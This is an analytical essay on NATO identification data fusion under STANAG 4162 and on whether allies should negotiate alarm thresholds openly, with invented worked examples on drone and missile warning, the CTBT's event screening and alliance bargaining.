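STANAG 4162, the Identification Data Combining Process, is a NATO standard for combining separate reports about an aircraft or ship into one identity. The best public accounts come from engineers who worked with it. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a prototype they built for a German air defence centre while supporting the drafting of the standard. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, written at Airbus, gives the fullest account of the calculation.

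Suppose that an unknown aircraft approaches two allied air defence centres. The steps below are the standard's, and the figures are invented.

The system matches each incoming report to a track so that it counts a missing IFF reply against the right aircraft. Each source makes a declaration, such as "no reply". Many sources use their own yes-or-no cutoff to decide what to declare, and the later steps have no record of how close the result was to that cutoff. Some thresholds therefore take effect before the standard calculation begins.

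A table called the source probability matrix converts the declaration into likelihoods by listing how probable each declaration is for each kind of target the source can tell apart. An IFF interrogator can tell aircraft with a working transponder from those without, but not friends from enemies. If it gets no reply from 5% of aircraft with a working transponder and from 99% of the rest, the likelihood vector for "no reply" is (0.05, 0.99). Allied systems exchange this vector. If partners have agreed on the tables beforehand, they can send a short reference to the vector instead of the numbers.

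The receiving system then uses a second table, the mapping matrix, to work out what a working transponder implies about whose aircraft it is. If 95% of the alliance's own aircraft have a working transponder, they fail to reply 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 9.7% of the time. Enemy and non-aligned aircraft, which lack the right codes, fail to reply 99% of the time. The 95% figure accounts for allies' broken equipment. A country that assumed its partners' transponders never failed would use 100% instead, and would treat a missing reply as about twice as strong evidence that an aircraft was not the alliance's own.

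Suppose a second source reports that the aircraft is off every declared route, which is true of 30% of own aircraft, 60% of enemy aircraft and 5% of non-aligned ones. The system multiplies the two sets of likelihoods, then applies Bayes' theorem. The base rate is the share of each group that the user expects in the area, which the standard calls the force mix ratio. In the table, both countries have the same evidence, but the border country expects ten times as many enemy aircraft as its neighbour.

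| | Own forces | Enemy | Non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of "no reply" | 0.097 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood of "off route" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.029 | 0.594 | 0.050 |
| Border country's force mix | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Border country's result | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Neighbour's force mix | 60% | 0.2% | 39.8% |
| Neighbour's result | 46% | 3% | 51% |

The last step assigns a label. NATO's vocabulary includes "unknown", "assumed friend", "friend", "neutral", "suspect" and "hostile", and a loss table states how bad each label would be for each kind of aircraft. The system weights the losses by the probabilities from the previous step and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. A real table has separate columns for own, enemy and non-aligned aircraft, both civil and military. A simplified one with three labels is enough to show the effect:

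| Label | Loss if enemy | Loss if not enemy | Expected loss, border country | Expected loss, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 100 | 75 | 97 |
| Suspect | 20 | 5 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Neutral | 100 | 0 | 25 | 3.1 |

The border country labels the aircraft "suspect" and its neighbour labels it "neutral". The loss table implies two thresholds, although nobody entered them directly. "Suspect" becomes the best label once the probability that the aircraft is an enemy passes about 6%, and "hostile" once it passes about 83%.

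The loss tables can also change with events. Bodenmüller, like Stroscher and Schneider, describes a separate table for each situation, such as when the alert state moves from peace to tension or when a target enters a zone in which a unit may defend itself. Suppose the border country's table for tension lowers the loss from calling a harmless aircraft "hostile" from 100 to 15, and raises the loss from calling an enemy "suspect" from 20 to 60. The boundary for "hostile" then falls from 83% to 14%, and the same evidence now makes the aircraft "hostile". If the neighbour hasn't declared the same alert state, it won't know why its partner's label changed.

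Bodenmüller and Stroscher and Schneider agree that allies should exchange likelihoods, not results. A partner's alarm is hard to read, as described earlier, and sharing results also risks counting base rates twice. The border country's result of 25% already includes its own force mix. If the neighbour treated those odds as fresh evidence and applied its own force mix on top, it would put the chance of an enemy at about one in 1,500, when the evidence supports 3%. If the neighbour simply adopted the 25%, it would be using a base rate it doesn't believe. Likelihoods avoid both mistakes because they don't depend on how common enemies are.

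The process also warns the operator when sources contradict one another, for example when one indicates that an aircraft is very likely an enemy and another that this is very unlikely. Bodenmüller adds a check that compares the combined evidence with the force mix and flags an aircraft if the evidence points strongly to a group that the user had called very rare. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the process for early warning, since the first aircraft of a surprise attack would fit that description. The check depends on further cutoffs for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which somebody also has to choose.

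### Who fills in the tables

The standard fixes the form of the calculation and of the messages, but does not appear to fix the base rates or the losses. According to Bodenmüller, the user must have the force mix ratio in advance. Stroscher and Schneider describe this ratio as data on how the user perceives the composition of forces, and write that the loss tables bring operational procedures and assessments into the process. They also say that the software needed to fit the process into a particular command centre is not standardised, and can affect performance as much as the calculation does.

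*User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration* (Krüger and Ziegler, 2008) goes further and proposes a method that lets operators adjust the process as a scenario changes. The method uses cognitive psychology to get the necessary probabilities from people who don't think in probabilities. This puts the decision close to those who know the situation, though the factory experiments described earlier give some reason to worry about how well operators would make it.

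A nation can apparently set its own base rates, losses and labels, and the papers mention no obligation to show them to a partner. The design would make it easy for a coalition commander to issue one set of tables to everybody, but the papers mention no requirement to do so and no body that approves national tables. Partners do have to agree on likelihoods, because a receiver can't interpret a reference to a predefined vector if it holds a different list.

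Some national judgements are easy to overlook. Bodenmüller extended the process to ships' AIS transponders, which the standard didn't then cover. These broadcast a ship's identity and position, though the messages are easy to fake. Each ship's number contains a three-digit code for its country of registration, and the software looks up that country's allegiance in a list. If two allies disagreed about whether a third country was neutral or hostile, that one entry in the list would give them different identities for the same merchant ship.

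Stroscher and Schneider studied how much imprecise inputs distort the result and were satisfied, provided the sensors were known. They give no figures, and they had helped to design the process. Their trials with live data went less well because the data didn't match the specifications, and they could tune the parameters only through intensive testing. A screen can also show the same word, "suspect", whether the probability is 7% or 80%. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argued that operators also need to know how far they can rely on a result, and that the measures then available didn't fully show this.

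A standards retailer lists the 2009 edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* as superseded, apparently on 8 May 2023. By the retailer's definition, a newer edition has fully replaced it, but the record doesn't name the replacement. The 2009 contents list confirms the structure that the engineers describe, with separate chapters on data exchange and on the decision about identity. It also has a chapter on how to combine sources whose errors are related. It lists "standardised requirements" for the process and for describing each type of source, but only "guidance" on which categories of aircraft or ship to distinguish.

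### When two units label one track differently

Much of what allies exchange is finished labels, sent over tactical data links such as Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network that connects allied aircraft, ships and ground units. Bodenmüller says the main weakness of exchanging identities over such links is that results from different systems are often not comparable in a joint mission.

NATO's rules for handling disagreements are in ADatP-16, its standard operating procedures for Link 16. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists three volumes, dated February 2006, in its August 2026 catalogue of current NATO standards. A companion document for forces that use several links at once has a classified supplement. The detailed rules are not public, but older American handbooks on Link 16 describe the general scheme.

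Under that scheme, only the unit with the best position data normally reports a given track. This avoids duplicate reports, but a radar that locates an aircraft precisely may provide little information about what it is. If another unit has identified the aircraft differently, its system can send a difference report, and the operators then usually resolve the disagreement by voice. If they can't, an authority named in the operation's orders can direct every unit to change the label.

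That authority decides whose threshold counts for the shared picture, but it doesn't combine the evidence or tell the overruled side how confident the other was. A unit with a low threshold and one with a high threshold could disagree about the same kind of track every day, and the procedure would settle each case without anybody noticing the pattern. An alliance could find such patterns with little effort if it logged its difference reports.

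### The planned network on NATO's eastern flank

Leaked German papers described the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative as a mesh of sensors from Finland to Romania. Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of NATO's Allied Land Command told a conference in Wiesbaden on 3 December 2026 that the aim was an initial counter-drone capability in 2027, according to Teige (2026), in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*. The first group has eight countries, including Latvia, and a development milestone for the common platform is complete. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, also gives 2027 as the date.

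The plan centres on a "data backbone", a shared network that each country connects to once. A team from US Army Europe and Africa and several allies tested it in Wiesbaden in June 2026. Within a week the team had received Lithuanian radar data and sent it to equipment that Finnish platoon leaders would use, an American engineer told Stars and Stripes (2026). By late June, six other nations had joined the United States on the network. Participants compared the old arrangement to a telephone switchboard, with hundreds or thousands of separate connections, and the new one to a radio channel.

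US Army commanders say the backbone could let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense*). But a government can keep full control over when its forces fire and still have no influence over how the track they fire at is labelled. That influence depends on whether the backbone carries radar data, as in the Lithuanian trial, or tracks that another country's program has already labelled.

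The planners' descriptions are mixed. Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO officer responsible for transformation, described the chain that starts when an acoustic sensor hears a drone: what happens to the raw data, how somebody processes it, how it reaches a neighbouring country, and how fast the response comes. He put processing before the data crosses the border. He also said the aim was to shorten the chain and use more AI and autonomy, including large language models. *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported in May that NATO wanted to run such a chain between at least two countries by the end of the year.

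*U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026) reports that American and British air defenders describe their goal as a "single integrated air picture". Trials called Digital Shield feed commercial counter-drone systems into that picture, and ASDNews (2025) reports that later rounds will add automated data fusion. Major General Christopher Norrie wants "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (quoted in Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving 'nation-to-nation kill web' on NATO's eastern flank*). A single picture needs one label for each track, or at least a rule for choosing one. Automated fusion also needs a rule for combining the detectors' outputs, with each detector's threshold reset to suit that rule.

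Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2026 that sharing sensor data was "a cultural, a process and a policy problem" rather than a technical one, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports a similar concern about NATO's cloud computing, which has to connect NATO and its 32 members while balancing each nation's control of its data against the others' access to it. These statements are about who may have the data, and neither Goffus nor the commanders mentioned who would set the thresholds applied to it. The first capability is due in 2027, and the engineers who configure the network may well settle that question by default.

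### Missile warning between Washington, Tokyo and Seoul

The link that the United States, Japan and South Korea activated in December 2023 is much narrower, since it covers only North Korean missiles. It replaced slower arrangements. Under a 2014 agreement, Japan and South Korea shared secret information on those missiles through the United States. A 2016 agreement let them share it directly, but political quarrels between the two countries nearly ended that agreement in 2019.

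Japan and South Korea each gain data on the part of a missile's flight that the other is better placed to track. South Korean radars are close to the launch sites, so they give Japan data on the early part of the flight. A radar in Japan 1,000 kilometres away can't detect a missile until it has climbed some 60 to 80 kilometres, because the Earth's curve hides it. When a missile comes down in the sea towards Japan, Japanese radars are closer and give South Korea data on the end of the flight. American satellites detect the heat of the launch itself.

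South Korean officials have described the shared data as an estimated launch point, a flight path and a predicted point of impact. This is more than an alarm but less than raw radar data, and it lets a receiver apply its own rule about which predicted impacts are dangerous. But a system must already have classified the object as a missile. The three governments have not published the criterion for entering an event into the link, or how uncertain the predicted impact point may be.

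Each government decides separately whether to warn its public, and two warnings from the spring of 2023, before the link existed, show how much discretion that leaves. In April, Japan told residents of Hokkaido to take shelter from a North Korean missile, then withdrew the warning after concluding that the missile would not land there. In late May, when North Korea launched a satellite rocket, the Seoul city government told residents to prepare to evacuate, and South Korea's interior ministry declared the message a mistake. Better shared data might have prevented the Hokkaido alert, which was based on an error about where the missile was going, but it wouldn't have helped in Seoul, where the city and the ministry disagreed about how to respond to the launch.

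### Event screening under the test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of governments negotiating openly over how to sort alarms. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it first have not done so. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs most of the monitoring network, which monitors the ground, oceans and air for signs of explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

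The network's International Data Centre lists tens of thousands of events a year, nearly all of them earthquakes. North Korea's six tests were the only announced nuclear explosions between 1999 and 2025, so the base rate was well under one nuclear test per 100,000 events.

Under the treaty's Protocol, the Centre has to apply "standard event screening criteria" to each event and screen out those consistent with natural causes or with non-nuclear human activity. An annex lists what the criteria may use, which for seismic events includes depth and the ratio of surface waves to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The deepest hole ever drilled goes down about 12 kilometres, so an event clearly located at 100 kilometres can't be a bomb. For shallow events, the ratio helps because an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size.

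The Protocol requires the bulletin to show numerically how far each event meets or fails the screening criteria, which makes the bulletin a form of score sharing. It also provides for extra criteria to suit different regions. An event that remains after screening is not an accusation. States have access to all the raw data, and they, not the Centre, make the final judgement on the nature of any event.

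Governments can't replace the standard criteria in the common bulletin with their own, but the Protocol gives each state the right to a second screening. If a state asks, the Centre must regularly and automatically apply that state's criteria to the Centre's standard products, free of charge, and send the state the results. The results count as the state's product, not the Centre's. A state can also have its own software installed at the Centre to calculate quantities that the standard procedures leave out. This largely removes the conflict between allies A and B, since neither has to accept the other's threshold and both can see how a common one treats the same event.

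The states also agreed on how to change the common criteria. The Preparatory Commission drafts them, the Centre's operational manual lists them, and the conference of member states approves the initial version once the treaty is in force. Until then, the criteria in use are provisional.

The comparison with missile warning is limited because a government has minutes to assess a missile track, while a state can study a seismic event for days. A false seismic alarm also leads only to more analysis or, at worst, a disputed inspection. But the slow part of the test ban system is agreeing on the criteria, which happens long before any event. The Centre can run two sets of criteria on the same data almost as quickly as one, and the same would be true of a radar track. The Protocol's drafters also included states that distrusted one another far more than NATO members do.

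### NATO's AI principles

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles contain no mention of error rates or thresholds.

Reliability comes closest to addressing the threshold. It requires AI applications to have explicit, well-defined uses, and to be tested for safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout their lives. A serious test of a threat classifier would have to measure hits and false alarms at some threshold, so the principle implies a threshold but doesn't require anyone to state it. The classifier in the opening example could be equally lawful, traceable and well tested at either country's threshold. Governability requires that people be able to notice unintended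 behaviour and switch a system off, but a system that misses half of all attacks because of its threshold is behaving as intended.

NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board, which began work in February 2023 on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their projects meet the principles. The announcement listed governability, traceability and reliability as qualities to turn into concrete checks, but it also included no error rates. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for a shared network of AI testing facilities. These could measure a classifier's whole ROC curve, which would be more useful to allies than a pass mark because each ally could then choose its own operating point.

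The principles currently leave the alarm threshold to whoever does the testing. Their wording on reliability allows for NATO procedures, national procedures or both, so two allies could certify the same classifier at different thresholds and both comply.

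## Negotiating thresholds openly or leaving them in each system

A NATO member can choose its own base rates, losses and thresholds, and apparently need not tell its partners what they are. Allies could instead negotiate these settings, so that every government relying on a shared system knows how often the system will miss attacks and raise false alarms. Negotiating openly here means sharing the settings with allies. Making them public is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

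### The case for negotiating

An alarm from ally A is much weaker evidence of an attack than one from ally B, but B's officers cannot establish this from peacetime experience. Nearly every alarm they receive from A in peacetime is false, whether A's system would catch 77% of attacks or 7%. They can learn how often A's system raises alarms but not how often it would catch an attack, and they would have to start counting again whenever A retrained its classifier.

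Negotiation would also let allies fit a system to the place where they use it. With Ralston's numerical rules, coalition partners could see the assumptions that verbal rules leave "hidden", and commanders could quickly adapt the numerical rules to a new theatre. The generic Patriot criteria that the RAF Tornado matched in 2003 covered missiles that Iraq didn't own. A British officer who had seen the list could have asked the Americans to remove those missiles from it.

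Partners also have information the commander lacks. Ralston lists factors that determine how serious an error would be, including the payloads enemy aircraft carry, the vulnerability of their likely targets, and the military and political damage from shooting down a friend. An American commander can estimate the payloads, but British ministers know better how much losing a Tornado to an ally would harm Britain.

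Disclosure alone might not have saved the Tornado, though. Anyone reading the criteria would also have needed to know how often IFF failed and which routes home crossed the batteries' range, and apparently nobody had put these facts together.

Allies that negotiate in peacetime also avoid arguing while a drone is in the air. NATO recently negotiated who may order pilots to shoot drones down. Members had long set national caveats, which limit how and where NATO may use their forces. Some allies complained that the caveats created rules that differed from country to country, according to a Politico story summarised in European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026). Members had discussed lifting them since at least October 2025. In July 2026, at a summit in Ankara, NATO leaders agreed to turn the peacetime policing of Baltic airspace into an air defence mission. Commanders will no longer need political consultations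 before shooting down a drone there, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). The Estonian Ministry of Defence says the new mission starts on 1 August.

The talks took at least nine months. An alliance could not hold such talks in the few minutes a border country has to react, and would not want to repeat them often.

As far as the public knows, the Ankara decision settled who may order a shot but not how sure they must be. It may not have settled what counts as a threat either. A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. European Pravda describes both as Ukrainian drones that had strayed, as many do because of Russian jamming. A stray drone can still kill people, but it isn't an attack. If one ally's engineers label such tracks as threats in their training data and another's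 label them as harmless, the two classifiers will disagree before anyone chooses a threshold, so negotiators would have to resolve the labeling difference first.

### The case for embedded thresholds

Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to design drones that score just below the threshold. How much an enemy would gain from knowing the threshold depends on what it would do otherwise. Suppose it can disguise a drone so that its average score falls from 70 to 60, and the disguise uses up a quarter of the payload. Against A's threshold of 62.7, the disguise raises the share of the full payload that gets through from 23% to 45%. Against B's threshold of 75.7, it makes almost no difference (72% without the disguise, 71% with it). An enemy that knew neither threshold would therefore disguise all its drones. Knowing which features of a radar track lower the score would help an enemy far more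 than knowing the threshold, and allies can negotiate thresholds without exchanging that knowledge.

An enemy gains more from knowing that two allies' thresholds differ. If it could reach either country, it would send all its disguised drones to B, where 72% would get through, instead of splitting them between the two and getting 58% through. It doesn't need a leaked document to learn this. By flying ten ordinary drones at a country and counting how often sirens sounded or fighters took off, it could tell A's threshold from B's about 95% of the time. It couldn't probe a missile warning system as easily, because it would have to launch missiles and couldn't see most of the response. Secrecy about thresholds therefore probably protects missile warning much better than drone defence.

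Governments also want to hide what their sensors can and can't do, so they often share only finished intelligence, such as briefings, rather than raw data (Erik Lin-Greenberg, *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Partners may also use what they receive for their own purposes. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence from the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

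Negotiators can avoid part of this problem because the likelihood ratio required for an alarm doesn't depend on sensor quality. Two governments can agree on a ratio of 20 without revealing anything about their radars.

Allies have to reveal more if they want to interpret each other's alarms. If A tells B only that its alarms multiply the odds of an attack by 66, B can't know whether A's system catches 77% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, or half as many attacks with half as many false alarms. If A adds that the absence of an alarm cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were, B has two equations in two unknowns and can work out both rates. So A must either reveal its hit rate or leave B unable to make full use of A's silence.

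Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. This could work well for a large alliance that wants to combine everyone's evidence. With only two allies it hides very little, because either ally could divide the joint likelihood ratio by its own to get the other's.

An embedded threshold also saves time, since nobody has to be consulted. Lin-Greenberg uses NATO's history to show how little time an alliance may have. Before 1978, NATO analysts thought the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left allied leaders a week to decide how to respond. Soviet modernisation cut these figures to 14 days and four days, and NATO responded by giving its commanders more authority to order defensive measures. When NATO later built defences against ballistic missiles,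 it considered authorising lower-level commanders to fire interceptors, because a missile would arrive before governments could confer.

These precedents support early negotiation as much as they support embedded thresholds, because governments had to agree in advance on what the commanders could do. Negotiated settings are slower only to change. If the enemy fields a new drone, an engineer can adjust a national system overnight, but 32 governments can't approve a new setting that quickly. Allies can avoid most of this delay by negotiating how many false alarms are as bad as one miss and letting engineers set the score threshold. If they have agreed on 1,000, an engineer who retrains the classifier can calculate the new threshold without consulting anyone.

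A less technical advantage of embedded thresholds is that governments can buy a radar together without having to agree on whose losses count more. In an open negotiation, B's cost ratio of 20 beside A's 1,000 would make B seem fifty times less concerned about an attack. At the euro prices suggested earlier, a miss costs A only five times as much as B, and much of the difference in ratios comes from B's busier airport, where a false alarm costs more. But B's ambassador would have to explain this to people who had just learned that B would miss 72 attacks in 100.

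Any common threshold between A's and B's favours one of them to some degree, even if the allies never discuss it. If governments don't choose the threshold, whoever configures the software will. The allies may then quarrel after a fatal accident, when one has to ask another for settings it has no right to see. Still, most systems never cause such an accident, and allies who avoid a quarrel for twenty years have gained something. This argument for not negotiating is strongest when each country acts only on its own alarms, and weak under a common command, where one alarm commits every ally.

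### Why allies fear different errors

The two allies' cost ratios reflect their fears about the alliance as well as geography and airports. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, wrote that an ally fears both abandonment, in which its partners don't help when it needs them, and entrapment, in which they drag it into a conflict it doesn't want. Firm support for a partner makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

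If A and B share scores but keep their own thresholds, each has grounds for one of these fears. About 49 of every 100 attacks score above A's threshold and below B's. In those cases A would launch fighters while B's system raised no alarm, which would look like abandonment to A. About 11,500 of every million events are harmless but score in the same range. B would repeatedly see A launch fighters at these and worry that one of the launches would end in a clash with a real enemy aircraft.

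The Baltic negotiation fits this pattern. Estonia had wanted the new mission since Russian fighters spent twelve minutes in its airspace in September 2025, according to *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* in the defence newsletter Großwald. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) lists the change among the decisions that directly strengthen the country's security. The countries that send the jets kept the right to attach caveats to their use. They may fear entrapment, but caveats can also come from domestic law or a shortage of aircraft.

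Snyder also argued that the dilemma was milder in a world of two superpowers than in one with several great powers. In 1984 neither the United States nor its European allies had an alternative alliance to turn to, and he thought this was a major reason NATO could tolerate so much open conflict. Allies who doubt one another more have to be more careful about disagreeing. The differences in outlook are also growing. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) describes an American administration that wants military AI quickly and resists regulation, and European governments that care more about safe and accountable use. A border country that depended on American fighters might accept an American threshold it thought too high. The agreed threshold would then reflect its fear of abandonment more than the harm it would suffer from missed attacks and false alarms.

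### Exaggeration at the bargaining table

Each government alone knows how much it minds a missed attack, and it has a reason to misstate this to partners who will use the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a sender with private information tells a receiver who acts on the report, when the two prefer somewhat different actions. In every equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

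The model's usual worked example shows how wide the ranges become. An ally's dislike of misses is a number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and only the ally knows it. A coalition commander wants to set the system's sensitivity to that number, while the ally always wants it a few points higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one it wants.

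| How much more sensitivity the ally wants | Most levels it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so its report carries no information |

When the difference is 5 points, the three levels are 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. The commander therefore learns least about the allies who care most about avoiding misses, because everyone in the top half of the scale gives practically the same answer.

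The joint thresholds calculated earlier for A and B show that the choice of unit also determines which ally can gain by exaggerating. If the allies count each other's false alarms equally, their true cost ratios of 1,000 and 20 give a joint threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 20. If A claims a cost ratio of 2,000, the joint threshold falls to 10, which is what A wants, and B's loss rises from 7,000 to 12,100. B can do almost nothing about this, because even claiming not to mind misses at all would barely change the sum. If they count misses equally, the joint threshold is about 255. B can then get the threshold it wants by claiming a ratio of 10 instead of 20, while A's exaggerations have almost no effect.

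One defence against overstatement is to use each government's stated ratio to set the threshold for its own sirens as well as the joint threshold. If A claimed a ratio of 2,000, its crews would get about 21,000 false alarms per million events instead of 11,700, and the extra loss at home would be larger than the gain from the joint threshold. A would still do best to overstate its ratio, but by about a third instead of doubling it.

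Another approach is to ask governments for less precise answers. Voting limits manipulation in the model by Li and colleagues, and so would asking governments to choose among three agreed cost ratios instead of naming their own. A government that wants a threshold slightly lower than the middle option would give might not think it worth claiming the extreme one.

Exaggeration is worse between competitors. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), two rival AI laboratories suspect each other of inflating warnings, and a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. Allies start with more trust, but letting a partner check the evidence would help them too.

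### Telling allies and telling the public

After the Ankara summit, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that the main change was to the authority of NATO's commander and the pilots, and that he couldn't go into the details. So the allies negotiated the rules among themselves and kept them from everyone else. This greatly reduces the risk that an enemy will learn the settings from the press, and it still lets partners interpret one another's alarms.

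A secret known to 32 governments is harder to keep than one known to a single air force. If each government had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 27%. Lin-Greenberg notes that American officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam for fear that communist sympathisers there would pass it on. Allies could plan for leaks by agreeing only on settings that would still work reasonably well if the enemy learned them. They could also share the most sensitive settings only with the countries that use the system.

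Closed talks may also produce better agreements. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) found, in theory and in the laboratory, that committee members who care about their reputations are worse at pooling what they know when their behaviour is more visible, both in discussion and in voting. Ministers also simplify when voters are listening. In October 2025 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, said that if drones don't belong to your state, you should shoot them down (Euronews, 2025). He left out what negotiators must decide when they set a threshold, such as how sure a pilot must be about whose drone it is.

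But the public has a strong claim to some information, since it suffers from both false alarms and missed attacks. Großwald notes that responsibility for a misidentification over Vilnius now lies with NATO's military command instead of a national capital, which makes it harder for a parliament to hold anybody to account. Governments could publish how many alarms a system raised in a year, how many led to a launch, and which body approved the settings. US senators published such counts for NORAD in 1980 without revealing its false-alarm rate or its thresholds.

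### Middle courses

Allies can share scores and let each country apply its own threshold. Each then gets the lowest loss the classifier allows, and neither has to state a cost ratio or has any reason to exaggerate one. But sharing scores exposes the sensor, because a partner who receives scores for many events can reconstruct most of what the classifier can do. It also doesn't help when a single decision commits both allies, and it doesn't close the 13-point gap that makes A fear abandonment and B fear entrapment.

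NATO now has roughly this arrangement in the Baltic, with a common default and a national override. Authority to fire runs from the alliance's commander through the air operations centre at Uedem to the pilot, unless the country that owns the jet has attached a caveat. The default saves time because a government that does nothing has accepted the agreed rule. A government can override it for domestic reasons that its allies don't share, such as public distrust of AI. In a 2018 survey cited by Lin-Greenberg, 43% of people in Turkey and 21% in Canada trusted AI.

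The override mostly benefits countries that own weapons. Poland has said that it will shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission, according to Defense One (2025), and it has the aircraft to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania don't operate fighters, so the caveats that matter over their territory are those of other countries. Each override also restores part of the patchwork of national rules. In October 2025 Euronews quoted an analyst who thought it "far-fetched" that caveats would soon disappear, and they did survive the Ankara reform. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu made the more modest demand that NATO's commander have greater clarity about the limits. A register of overrides that all allies could read would provide this, and its main drawback would be some embarrassment.

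Allies can also agree on settings for each alert level before anything happens. NATO's rules of engagement already work somewhat like this. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs the alliance's military committee, told reporters that they vary with the threat, and that the decision may rest with the pilot or go all the way up to the Supreme Allied Commander. For classifier thresholds, the allies would have to agree on a base rate for each level, and the formula would supply the rest. With invented base rates, A and B would get these settings:

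| Alert level | Share of events that are attacks | A's threshold | A's hit and false-alarm rates | B's threshold | B's hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 10,000 | 62.7 | 77%, 1.2% | 75.7 | 28%, 0.02% |
| Tension | 1 in 1,000 | 55.0 | 93%, 6.7% | 68.0 | 58%, 0.26% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 47.3 | 99%, 23% | 60.3 | 83%, 2.1% |

The gap between the allies' thresholds is 13 points at every alert level, because it depends only on how each ally weighs false alarms against missed attacks. They could negotiate those weights once, in peacetime, and then argue only about which alert level applies.

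That argument could be the most damaging part. If attacks became as common as in the crisis row while the allies still used their peacetime settings, A's loss would be almost seven times the lowest possible and B's about two and a half times. An enemy planning a surprise attack would try to cause this by making everything look calm. Somebody must also have the authority to raise the level quickly. The proposal put to allies before Ankara would let NATO's commander set the readiness levels of equipment without formal approval, and the same officer could presumably switch between agreed thresholds. Switching to the crisis settings when there is no crisis would also do harm, because A's crews would hear false alarms from 23% of harmless events.

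The least demanding option is a joint review after false alarms, which allies could add to any of the other options or adopt while leaving every threshold embedded in its system. It would give a partner the right to ask what happened, which Britain lacked after the Tornado accident. The allies would find out whether an error came from the threshold, the classifier or, as at NORAD in 1980, a faulty chip.

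The allies couldn't review every false alarm. At A's peacetime threshold there are about 11,700 in a million events, which at an hour each would keep six or seven analysts busy for a year. Reviewing only those that led somebody to launch fighters or sound sirens would be manageable, but each meeting would create some pressure to raise the threshold, because the allies would see only cases that a higher threshold might have prevented and no misses. To correct for this, the reviewers should also examine a sample of events that scored just under the threshold, the results of test flights, and every drone whose wreckage was found without anyone having raised an alarm.
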